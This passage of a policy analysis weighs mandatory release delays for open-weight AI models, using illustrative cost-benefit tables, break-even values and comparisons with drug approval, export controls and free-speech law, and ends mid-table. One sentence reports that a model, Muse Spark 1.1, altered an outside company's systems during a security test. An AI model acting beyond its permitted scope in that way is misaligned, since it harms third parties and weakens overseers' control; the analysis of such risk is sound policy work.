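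VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since September. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that VulnCheck counted only flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard counts every patch that maintainers have released. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put the dashboard figure at 421 in early September, so it rose by about 208 in eight weeks. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the other flaws already reported to them. They may speed up, since many of the reports are recent, but a 30-day or 90-day delay would end long before they finished.

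The number of flaws is also a poor measure of how much harm the fixes prevented. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of one set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, has found attacks on only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the low number could also mean that many fixes arrived in time, or that attackers didn't yet have tools good enough to use the flaws.

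Extra staff to check reports and write patches might therefore add more to P(t) than extra weeks. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. In sensitivity tests by Landolt and colleagues, success at testing and writing patches affected the defender's losses more than success at finding flaws.

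Defenders also gain less from a delay on open weights if they have already had early access to a comparable closed model. When GLM-5.3 was ready in August, Glasswing's partners had been using such a model for about four months. At Commey's baseline rates, the first 30 days of early access raise the chance of a successful head start by 18 percentage points, but 30 more days after four months raise it by only 6 points. A new delay would mainly help the small companies and volunteers who had been left out, if they got access this time.

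### How long users take to install patches

A patch protects only the people who install it. CyberScoop reports that the telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that the median time to patch a flaw fully had risen from 32 to 43 days. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using, and the organisations had completely fixed only 26% of these, down from 38% a year earlier. The 43-day median may therefore cover only the flaws that were eventually fixed. According to CPO Magazine, the data end in October 2025, several months before Mythos Preview.

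A more recent figure is no better. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were already using. This doesn't prove that patching has slowed since Verizon's study, because Moody's and Verizon may have studied different organisations or started counting at different points.

Anthropic found that maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Suppose defenders identify a flaw on the first day of a delay and release a patch exactly two weeks later. If organisations then install it at a constant rate, the share protected on publication day would be:

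| Median time to install | 30-day delay | 90-day delay | 180-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 23% | 71% | 93% |
| 87 days | 12% | 45% | 73% |

These estimates are too high for most flaws, since few will be found on the first day and some organisations never install the patch. They may be too low for browsers and phones that update automatically.

Releasing patches during the wait also gives attackers clues. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of vulnerability exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). Many organisations will still be exposed at that point. A delay can help by forcing attackers to study the patches with older tools while users install them. But if defenders release most of their patches in the last week of the delay, attackers will soon have both the patches and the new model.

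### Fraud and biology

Commey notes that the distinction between having a capability and deploying protection is clearer in cybersecurity than in most fields. The two are harder to separate in fraud. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email account. The bank could have used the model the same way after publication, so this case isn't evidence that a head start helps.

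A delay could help if email providers used it to generate scams with the new model and train their filters on them. A large provider can turn on a new filter for all its customers within days, so even a 30-day delay might be long enough. The protection probably wouldn't last as long as a software patch, because scammers can change their wording to get past a filter, while a properly fixed flaw stays fixed.

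In biology, some of the most important preparations take much longer than 90 days. Britain authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Defenders who don't know which disease an attacker would choose may not be able to start developing a vaccine. Access to the AI model wouldn't remove the need for trials and factories.

Companies that make DNA to order could act sooner, testing whether the model helps customers disguise dangerous orders and improving their screening within weeks. But an attacker could still go to a supplier that doesn't screen. For biological threats, P(t) is therefore likely to be small at 30 or 90 days, so the case for a delay of that length depends mostly on whether testing finds a danger that would stop the release.

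## Fixed waits, deadlines and conditions for release

A 30-day delay prevents severe harm only if somebody tests the model or prepares for its release during those days. The wording of the law affects whether anybody does, and it also determines which models have to wait. A rule that covers every publisher would hold back a small translation model for as long as a model that can break into computer networks.

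### Four rules on the same terms

Suppose ten open-weight models are ready in a year. Eight are ordinary models with no severe faults, and each day of delay to one of them costs its users $1 million. The other two are highly capable and have the same stakes as in the earlier testing example. For each, complete testing would prevent $400 million of expected harm, testers find faults at a rate of 0.05 a day, and each day of delay costs a net $7 million. The table shows the yearly net benefit of four rules, rounded to the nearest $10 million.

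| Rule | If it works as intended | What could go wrong | Net benefit in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model waits 30 days | −$40 million | Nobody tests the capable models | −$660 million |
| Only models above a capability threshold wait 30 days | $200 million | One capable model scores just below the threshold | $100 million |
| A reviewer has 30 days to object, and clears ordinary models in 3 | $180 million | The reviewer never gets to one of the capable models | −$130 million |
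| Release follows a set list of tests, which takes 21 days for capable models and 1 day for ordinary ones | $220 million | The tests on capable models take 60 days | −$330 million |

The fixed wait does worst mainly because it delays the ordinary models too. That delay costs users $240 million, more than the gain from testing the capable models. With five ordinary models instead of eight, the same rule would have a net benefit of about $50 million.

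Under a fixed wait, reviewers have no decision to make, so nobody can lobby them for a favourable one. But a fixed wait also doesn't require anyone to test the model. Developers would try to start the waiting period early, and might save up improvements for fewer, larger releases because every new version would have to wait another 30 days. If the law exempted updates, a developer could publish a weak model first and replace it with a much stronger "update".

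A threshold spares ordinary models but rewards developers for low scores, so a developer close to the threshold has little reason to bring out everything its model can do. The reviewer also has to keep adjusting the threshold, because a fixed one covers more models every year as abilities improve, while a relative one, like DeepSeek's tiers, loosens whenever a rival publishes something stronger. A reviewer worried about missing a dangerous model might set the threshold too low. In the example, a threshold that also caught four ordinary models would cost their users $120 million.

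Under the 1938 American drug law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA acted, and the FDA could extend its review to 180 days at most. Under a similar rule for models, a developer can gain by answering questions slowly until the time runs out. The rule can prevent this by starting the clock only when the application is complete, but then a reviewer who wants more time can keep calling it incomplete. Staffing also matters, since a 30-day wait achieves nothing if nobody examines the model. Even with enough staff, reviewers may rush as the deadline approaches, as drug reviewers probably did.

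Tying release to completed tasks gives the developer a reason to pay for faster testing, because the wait ends once the tasks are done. But the list may include tasks outside the developer's control. By November 2026, open-source maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, so a rule that required every patch would work almost like a ban. It would be more practical to require that the makers of a few widely used programs have shipped their fixes. A final date would also limit the damage from slow tests. If the 60-day tests in the table found faults at an even pace and the law allowed release on day 30 even if they were unfinished, the loss would fall from $330 million to about $100 million.

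All these figures assume a 50% chance that someone acts on a dangerous finding in time. If a power to refuse release raised that chance to 80%, 30 days of testing would be worth almost $190 million more for each capable model. This increase is far larger than the differences among the last three rules when they work as intended.

### The reviewer's fear of visible harm

A reviewer who wants to avoid blame will give too little weight to the harm that delay causes. Investigators can find out who approved a model that helped cause a disaster, but people who would have benefited from getting a useful model a month earlier may never know that a reviewer held it back.

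In the earlier example, where release brings $1 billion in benefits and a severe fault causes $21 billion in harm, a reviewer deciding immediately would accept up to a 4.8% chance of a severe fault. A reviewer who counts all of the harm but only a tenth of the lost benefits would require a chance below 0.48%. If the chance starts at 4%, getting it that low takes 43 days of testing that finds no severe fault, compared with 21 days under the stopping rule that counts both benefits and harm fully. If 40% of severe faults never show up in tests, testing can't lower the chance below 1.6%, so this reviewer would never approve the model.

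The one-tenth is only an illustration, and pressure can also make reviewers more lenient. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, traces the exemption of open weights from the US review partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and a group called the Little Tech Association. Companies that sell chips notice a delay at once and have the resources to complain, while a rural clinic that misses a month of better X-ray readings probably doesn't. A reviewer might therefore be too lenient with developers that have powerful allies and too strict with the rest.

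A lapse rule partly offsets the reviewer's fear of blame, because the reviewer can't avoid a decision by doing nothing. But a nervous reviewer may still refuse release on the last day. Requiring the reviewer to publish an estimate of what users lose from each week of delay would make that loss easier to see under any rule that involves a decision.

### Does drug-style approval suit open weights?

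Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a firm may go ahead. A review with the power to refuse release meets this definition, unlike a fixed wait. They argue that such systems work for drugs because certain conditions hold. The table compares four of these conditions with the situation for open weights.

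| Condition | Drugs | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | The regulator reviews a specific molecule | Fine-tuning and added software change what a model can do, and no clear line separates a copy from a new product |
| Known firms | The companies are few enough to supervise and employ staff to deal with regulators | The original developers are mostly known, but many of the people who modify and run copies are not |
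| Measurable risks | Researchers have long experience with harms such as liver damage | Testers can measure some skills, but have no established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Observable testing | Companies register trials, and outside clinics take part | Developers can test in private, and regulators may never see a modified copy |

Fine-tuned copies make the product hardest to define. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. If 1% of them needed a review, there would be about 2,000 reviews, roughly twice the number of drug approvals that Carpenter and colleagues studied (1,034 over a 59-year period). "Open" is also hard to define. The Abundance Institute (2024), a technology policy group, expects dozens or even hundreds of degrees of openness. A rule about public downloads might miss a developer that sends its weights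 to 10,000 registered customers.

A legislature could regulate only the first publication of a model and require the developer to test what the weights can do after hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. People who make copies would then need no approval. This suits open development better than making the original developer answer for every later version. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes how open-source developers in California persuaded lawmakers to change bills that assumed one company controls a product after release. But testing only the original would miss dangers that depend on data or methods nobody has yet.

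The largest developers come closest to meeting the condition about known firms. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators may notice it even if the developer tells nobody. Drug companies also have a reason to behave well, because they will need the same regulator's approval for their next product, while a volunteer who publishes only one fine-tuned model has much less reason to.

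Observing tests is difficult even for drugs. Companies that won approval for new drugs in 2008 had committed to 85 further studies, but five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments, according to a finding cited by Carpenter and Ezell. This is a reason not to let developers publish weights, which nobody can withdraw, in return for a promise to finish testing afterwards.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. American drug regulation began in 1906 with the power to remove products already on sale and developed over decades as testing improved. They suggest that governments could learn from lighter rules first, such as registration and reporting. They also recognise that if governments go slowly, a severe harm may occur before the regulator has learned how to prevent it.

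### When foreign developers aren't bound

Most of the capable open models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), so an American rule that bound only American publishers would not cover them.

Suppose an American developer has to hold back weights for 30 days, and they would be worth $10 million a day more to users than older open models. The wait costs users $300 million. If a Chinese model worth $9 million a day more than the older models is already available, the wait costs them only $30 million. But attackers can switch to the Chinese model too, so the wait also prevents much less of the misuse that both models make possible. The developer can still use the wait to find a severe fault that only the American model has.

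The effects on the developer and on the choice of models could be larger. The American company would lose revenue and feedback during the wait, and some users might stay with the Chinese model afterwards. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China, but would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier to hijack than American ones, which would make that shift riskier. A government might also worry about depending on a rival country's technology, and CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the future of open weights as a question of AI sovereignty. These concerns apply much more to a permanent shutdown than to a 30-day wait, which would rarely make a firm switch suppliers.

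China could adopt a rule of its own. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance these goals. Countries with weaker rules might attract developers, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that European drug regulators moved towards the stricter American standards over time.

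The United States could also regulate access to foreign models instead of their publication. MacCarthy proposes making compliance with American safety rules a condition of entering the US market. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate users.

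Peng's objection is strongest for sophisticated attackers. Opportunistic attackers are more likely to give up if the main websites drop a model, and they accounted for about three-quarters of the postponed misuse in the earlier 30-day example. Few of them could run a model as large as Kimi K3 on their own hardware. But a host outside American jurisdiction could still offer them the model, so restricting access this way would prevent only part of the misuse, while every law-abiding American firm would lose the model completely.

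### What export controls can do

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person, even one living in the United States, could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. The government had only one company to order, and that company could cut off access because it ran the models as a service.

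An export control could work as a waiting rule if it required an American developer to get a licence before posting weights that anyone abroad could download. Once the weights are public, the control can prevent very little. Just Security says that export controls on open models would force publishers to check who their users are, which would destroy the openness that makes these models useful, and would do little about misuse in the United States.

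Khawam argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints, and chips may be one of them. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports keeping powerful chips from China because he believes its developers can't train models stronger than America's without them. If that is right, chip controls would make comparable Chinese weights arrive later, so a delay on American weights would hold attackers back for longer. The delay would also hurt users more, because they would have fewer good alternatives. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues instead that export controls fail to achieve their aims and cause serious unintended harm.

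### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a rule that stops someone from publishing weights might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The best-known precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who needed the State Department's permission to share an encryption program. According to Lawfare, the department refused permission for both the source code and an academic paper about it. A district court held that both were speech and that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before it happens.

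People can't learn what a developer thinks by reading billions of weights, as they can by reading source code. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that the government may therefore restrict weights because of what they do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

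The usual protections are clear standards, quick decisions, a right to go to court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. An approval system with no time limit would be the easiest to challenge. A short review fits these protections much better if permission is automatic when the government misses the deadline. A fixed wait leaves no room for officials to punish views they dislike, but it makes every publisher wait, even when there is no evidence that the model is dangerous.

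Anthropic has drafted a bill that would put the burden on the government. *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Critics quoted in *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) object to technology companies deciding how many deaths are acceptable. The two limits also differ widely in monetary value. If each person would have lived another 40 years, 50 deaths are valued at $200 million at $100,000 per life-year, a fifth of the limit for damage.

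The word "imminent" could matter more than either number, and Anthropic hasn't published the full text that might define it. A model with a 4% chance of causing $21 billion in harm has an expected harm of $840 million, but a judge might not call a 4% chance imminent. In that case, the bill would do nothing in many of the cases where testing is most valuable.

### Who wants which rule

Few people in the 2026 debate openly defend banning all open weights. Participants disagree mostly about whether a government should test these models before release and what it may do with the results.

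Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of 24 July, accepts that open weights carry distinct risks but opposes "premature restrictions". It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and calls for protections tied to demonstrated harms. But once the weights are public, a demonstration of harm may come too late to help.

Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and doubts that wide access always favours defenders. He fears that in biology, attackers might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while the defence took years. His statement sets no time limit for the tests, but he says testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement.

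Both sides have money at stake. The letter's signers include Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Hugging Face, which sell the chips, computing or hosting that open models need. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Masnick (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that it has released no open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, has charged that more scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competition. OpenAI's interests are more mixed. It signed the letter late, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that it also wants required evaluations before release. These interests don't show that any of the arguments are wrong. But the letter doesn't estimate the harm that testing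 might prevent, and Anthropic's statement doesn't estimate what users would lose while they wait.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but wants the US review to cover open weights. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. It would be strange to exempt the successor from review, since Meta can't take the weights back once they are published. Some people object that testing is pointless because users can strip out the safeguards. MacCarthy answers that closed models have the same weakness. A better reply, suggested by OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, is to test the model with its safeguards removed.

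Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, fears that a review would never end. His July article *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) predicted that the US government would probably ban or indefinitely delay open models well above the level of GLM-5.2. He expected reviews of open models to run more slowly because closed models are easier to secure and their makers have better lobbyists. His newsletter also signed the industry letter. The prediction had not come true by early December. Developers have since published the stronger GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the US review reportedly exempts American open weights. But his worry about slow reviews is reasonable, given how a nervous reviewer might behave. In the earlier example of users' losses, an indefinite delay would cost $1,731 million, compared with $275 million for a 30-day delay.

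The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes drug-style approval for AI but considers the current informal review even worse. The government never explained what made Fable too dangerous to release or what later made it safe enough, and the companies had no formal way to appeal. A developer that doesn't know the standard can't predict how long it will wait, so it may plan for the longest delay or give up on publishing. Cato wants Congress to pass a law limited to significant risks, with checks on the regulator. By September, senators were negotiating a much broader bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would also create a duty of care for AI companies and override state laws.

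Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations propose matching a model's openness to how much safety its developer has demonstrated. Most models could stay fully open. Approved researchers could download riskier ones, and others could work with them in a controlled environment without getting the weights. This would reduce what users lose during a wait, because many could start work before full release. However, Özcan and colleagues set no dates, and they accept that some future models may never be safe enough to publish.

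The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, would instead give developers a reason to publish. The leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. A laboratory that makes its money from closed models might be glad if its open model failed, so the evaluator would also have to check that the developer had really tried to make it safe.

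## A worked estimate for delays of 30, 90 and 180 days

The calculation below combines the four terms for one invented open-weight model. Every input is illustrative, so the results show how the terms interact but are not a basis for deciding how long a government should hold back a real model.

### The inputs and the result

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Users' benefits beyond their best alternative | $10 million on the first day, halving every 120 days |
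| Ordinary misuse beyond what attackers can already do | $3 million on the first day, halving every 120 days |
| Chance of a severe fault | 1% |
| Net harm from publishing a model with that fault | $50 billion |
| Chance that someone acts on a finding in time | 80% |
| Detection rate | 0.05 a day |
| Harm that defenders prevent if they finish in time | $500 million |
| Rate at which defenders finish, μ | 2.5 a year (146 days on average) |
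| Rate at which attackers find a substitute, λ | 0.95 a year (384 days on average) |

The last two values are the illustrative baseline in Commey's model. Benefits and misuse both shrink because better models give users and attackers alternatives. The $50 billion is an average over all the possible outcomes of publishing a faulty model. It could represent a one-in-ten chance of a $500 billion disaster.

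A 30-day delay costs users $275.4 million in benefits and prevents $82.6 million of ordinary misuse, for a net cost of $192.8 million. Testing can prevent at most 1% × $50 billion × 80%, or $400 million, of harm. Testers find 78% of faults by day 30, so testing prevents $311 million. Defenders have an 18% chance of a successful head start, which is worth $89 million. The table gives the same calculation for all three delays, in millions of dollars.

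| | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits lost, net of misuse postponed | −193 | −491 | −783 |
| Severe harm prevented by testing | +311 | +396 | +400 |
| Harm prevented by defenders' preparation | +89 | +208 | +296 |
| **Net benefit** | **+207** | **+112** | **−87** |

(The 90-day column is off by one because of rounding.)

The 90-day delay is better than no delay but $95 million worse than the 30-day one. Days 31 to 90 cost $298 million, while testing prevents another $85 million of harm and defenders prevent another $118 million. From day 91 to day 180, testers have almost nothing left to find, and the additional $89 million of harm that defenders prevent is less than a third of the cost.

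The best delay is about 36 days, with a net benefit of $211 million. Any delay from 20 to 60 days achieves at least 86% of that amount. A delay longer than about 137 days does more harm than good.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table changes one assumption in each row and leaves the rest alone. Figures are again in millions of dollars.

| Change | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
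| None | +207 | +112 | −87 |
| The chance of a severe fault is 0.1% | −72 | −244 | −447 |
| The detection rate is 0.01 a day | 0 | −46 | −153 |
| Defenders get no early access | +118 | −96 | −383 |
| Benefits and misuse shift later instead of disappearing | +395 | +589 | +667 |
| Users lose their benefits, but misuse only shifts later | +127 | −93 | −411 |
| Benefits start at $3.4 million a day | +389 | +575 | +651 |

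With a fault probability of 0.1%, testing prevents a tenth as much harm, but users lose just as much. At 30 days, testing and defenders together prevent $121 million in harm, less than the delay's cost of $193 million. The 30-day delay breaks even at a fault probability of about 0.33%. Below about 0.18%, no delay is worthwhile, because even the first day costs more than the harm it prevents.

Slow testing has a similar effect. At a detection rate of 0.01, testers find only 26% of faults by day 30, and a 30-day delay just breaks even. They find more by day 90, but the extra 60 days cost more than the extra findings are worth.

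If defenders get no access to the model, their term is zero. The 30-day delay still has a net benefit because testing alone prevents more harm than the delay costs. At 90 days, testing prevents $396 million of harm but the delay costs $491 million, a net cost of $95 million.

The estimate changes most if we assume that a delay only postpones the benefits and misuse, without removing any of either. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the cost of a 180-day delay then falls from $783 million to $29 million, which turns a net loss of $87 million into a net gain of $667 million, and the best delay is nearly eleven months. But this assumption rarely fits commercial use. Assuming that only the misuse is postponed makes delays less worthwhile, and the 90-day delay becomes a net loss.

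The last row uses a figure closer to the available data. Nagle and Yue's reverse test implied that all open models together saved users at most $3.4 million a day in 2025. If one new model is worth that much, its benefits barely exceed the harm from its ordinary misuse, and waiting costs very little. But publishing such a model untested would do more harm than good on average, so a mandatory delay produces the gains in that row only if the developer would otherwise have published at once.

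The defenders' $500 million is hard to justify. Ordinary misuse adds up to $519 million over the model's whole life, and only $184 million of it remains after a 180-day delay, so defenders can't prevent $296 million of it. Most of the $500 million would have to come from larger attacks, such as break-ins at major companies that take months to prepare, but the rest of the calculation leaves these out. An analyst without evidence of such attacks should count only ordinary misuse. If preparation would block 30% of the misuse that remains after the delay, the net benefit becomes +$141 million at 30 days, −$57 million at 90 and −$351 million at 180.

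The calculation also leaves out false alarms. Suppose testers wrongly report a severe fault in 5% of safe models, and developers never publish those models. Each model's weights would still have been worth about $1 billion to society after 30 days, net of ordinary misuse, so false alarms cost an average of $50 million for each model reviewed. That reduces the net benefit of the 30-day delay by about a quarter. The net benefit would fall by about as much if the rule led 5% of developers to give up on publishing.

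### How wrong each input can be

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to assessing proposals for public spending and regulation, requires officials to provide at least a sensitivity analysis and a set of switching values for the preferred option. A switching value is the level an input would have to reach for the option to stop being worthwhile. US officials usually call it a break-even value.

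HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) shows how to find one: write out the net value, set it to zero and solve for the input in question. In its example, a project with an initial cost of £2 million breaks even if that cost rises to about £2.58 million. For the fault probability in a 30-day delay, the same method gives

**p\* = (C − M − P) / (H × a × (1 − e^(−rt))) = (193 − 89) / (50,000 × 0.8 × 0.777) ≈ 0.33%**

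with the dollar amounts in millions. The table gives the break-even value of each main input, with the others unchanged.

| Input | Assumed value | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a severe fault | 1% | 0.33% | 0.72% | 1.22% |
| Net harm from the fault | $50 billion | $17 billion | $36 billion | $61 billion |
| Chance that someone acts on a finding | 80% | 27% | 57% | 97% |
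| Detection rate per day | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.014 | No rate is enough |
| Harm that defenders could prevent | $500 million | $0 | $231 million | $647 million |
| Users' benefits on the first day | $10 million | $17.5 million | $11.6 million | $9.2 million |

The delay is worthwhile if the first five inputs are above these values, or if users' benefits are below theirs. The 30-day result holds despite fairly large errors, since the delay would still break even if the fault were a third as likely as assumed, or if users' benefits were 70% higher. The 90-day result changes sign if users' benefits are 16% higher than assumed, and no one can estimate the daily value of an unreleased model that precisely.

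HM Treasury also warns that people who prepare proposals tend to overestimate benefits and underestimate costs and timescales. It tells officials to correct for this with explicit adjustments, based where possible on how wrong similar forecasts have been. No such record exists for AI release delays, but it is easy to calculate how large an adjustment would change the answer. The 90-day delay becomes a net loss if testing and defenders together prevent 19% less harm than expected, and the 30-day delay becomes one if they prevent 52% less.

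Several modest errors can also combine. Suppose the chance of a fault is 0.5% instead of 1%, the chance that someone acts on a finding is 60% instead of 80%, and the harm defenders could prevent is $250 million instead of $500 million. Any one of these changes alone would leave the 30-day delay with a net benefit of at least $52 million, but all three together produce a net loss of $32 million, which a test that changes one input at a time would miss.

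### Thousands of combinations at once

Commey's simulation varies thirteen inputs together across chosen ranges, in 2,048 combinations. They include how quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes, the amount of opportunistic misuse, the benefits of access and the harm from being unable to recall the weights. The table gives the full results for all four policies.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
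|---|---|
| Publish at once with default safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders early access, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep the model hosted or otherwise controlled | 18.3% |
| Publish at once with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

To see how much these shares depend on the ranges, Commey repeated the exercise with narrower and wider ones. The share of combinations in which controlled access was best rose from 7.7% with the narrow ranges to 32.3% with the wide ones, although the equations and baseline values stayed the same. The wide ranges included cases with much more opportunistic misuse and cases in which wider access brought no extra benefit, both of which favour controlled access. An analyst could therefore move the result a long way towards a preferred answer by choosing the ranges.

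Commey's results are more useful for showing which inputs matter most. Controlled access was the best option in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. Controlled access's share fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of access rose from the lowest quarter to the highest. The speed at which attackers find substitutes mattered less, lowering the share from 25.3% to 12.9% between the same quarters. Better data on misuse and users' benefits might therefore help settle the choice more than another study of how far open models trail closed ones.

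The simulation provides little support for any particular number of days. At the baseline values, the best policy was a defender-first window of 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this length as a recommendation because it lies close to the simulation's two-year maximum. The window also scored only slightly better than immediate release with safeguards (−1.067 against −1.112). In 118 of the 642 combinations where a defender-first window was best, it led by a negligible margin of less than 0.01. In some near-ties, the best window was either a few days or almost two years.

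Even the wide ranges leave out some uncertainty, because Commey fixed both the discount rate, at 35% a year, and the rule for how quickly harm grows as attackers pull ahead of defenders.

### When the catastrophe is very unlikely

A 1% chance of a severe fault is already hard to estimate, and for some disasters the chance may be one in 10,000 or less. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls this a major blind spot in the analysis that US agencies must do. The usual methods work when analysts can estimate the probability of each harm with reasonable confidence, but decision science offers no agreed solution for when they can't.

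In the worked example, 99 out of 100 models have no severe fault, so a 90% confidence interval for severe harm would run from zero to zero, even though the average harm is $500 million. HM Treasury warns that such intervals often fail to capture rare extreme outcomes, and gives a pandemic as an example. It also cautions that calculating the value of keeping options open can create "spurious accuracy", because the analyst still has to supply the probabilities. This also applies to the option value in L(t).

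Break-even analysis doesn't require a precise probability, because decision-makers only have to judge whether the true chance is above or below the break-even value. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the US government's instructions for analysing regulations, strongly recommends break-even values under the name "threshold analysis", though only as one aid to a decision. A 2023 revision replaced that version, but the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed the budget office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text.

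Security agencies have used break-even analysis where probability estimates were especially poor. When the United States proposed stricter document checks at its land borders, officials could not tell from the available data how much terrorism the checks would prevent. RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* introduced a break-even framework for that rule, which let officials ask how much the checks would have to reduce the risk of terrorism to justify their cost.

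#### The value put on a life

For deadly disasters, the break-even probability also depends on the dollar value assigned to a life. With the other inputs unchanged, the 30-day delay breaks even when the probability of the disaster multiplied by its harm is about $166 million. The table converts this figure into probabilities, assuming that each person killed would have lived another 40 years.

| Deaths in the disaster | At $100,000 per life-year | At $300,000 per life-year |
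|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 72 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 240 | 1 in 720 |
| 1 million | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 72,000 |

The two columns use values of $4 million and $12 million per death. When economists examined US border security rules, studies of ordinary workplace risks suggested an average of about $6.5 million, and people's dread of terrorism might justify doubling it. Dread of an AI-assisted pandemic might justify a similar increase, but this would only halve the break-even probability, which depends far more on the number of deaths.

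An analyst who raises the value of a life has to use the higher value in every term of the estimate. In the original example, if all of the harm consists of deaths, tripling the value would raise the harm from $50 billion to $150 billion and lower the break-even probability from 0.33% to 0.11%. But if $3 million of the $10 million in daily benefits also consists of lives saved, that part triples too. The break-even probability then falls only to 0.29%.

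#### Judging which side of the line a risk is on

Dividing the disaster into steps may help in judging whether its probability is above or below a break-even value such as 1 in 240. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model gives real help with a mass-casualty attack, a 30% chance that a capable group then uses it, and a 10% chance that the attack succeeds. The combined chance is 0.3%, just below the break-even value for a $50 billion disaster.

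The probabilities of the three steps have to be multiplied; adding them would give 50%. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* lists adding probabilities among the mistakes US officials made while domestic security spending rose by more than $1 trillion in the decade after the attacks of September 2001. It also criticises officials for concentrating on worst cases and for citing relative instead of absolute risks. Someone who reports that a model doubles the chance of a disaster should also say whether the chance rises from 1% to 2% or from one in a million to two in a million.

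Dividing the disaster into steps doesn't remove the uncertainty. If each of the three estimates could be three times too high or too low, the combined chance could be anywhere from 0.01% to 8%. Reporting the result honestly means giving that range and showing that the break-even value falls inside it.

Decision-makers can still compare how badly each choice might turn out. One measure is regret, which is how much more net benefit they would have gained by choosing the best delay for the true probability. In the table, the assumed chance of a severe fault is either 0.1% or 3%, and the other inputs are unchanged.

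| Delay | Regret if the chance is 0.1% | Regret if the chance is 3% |
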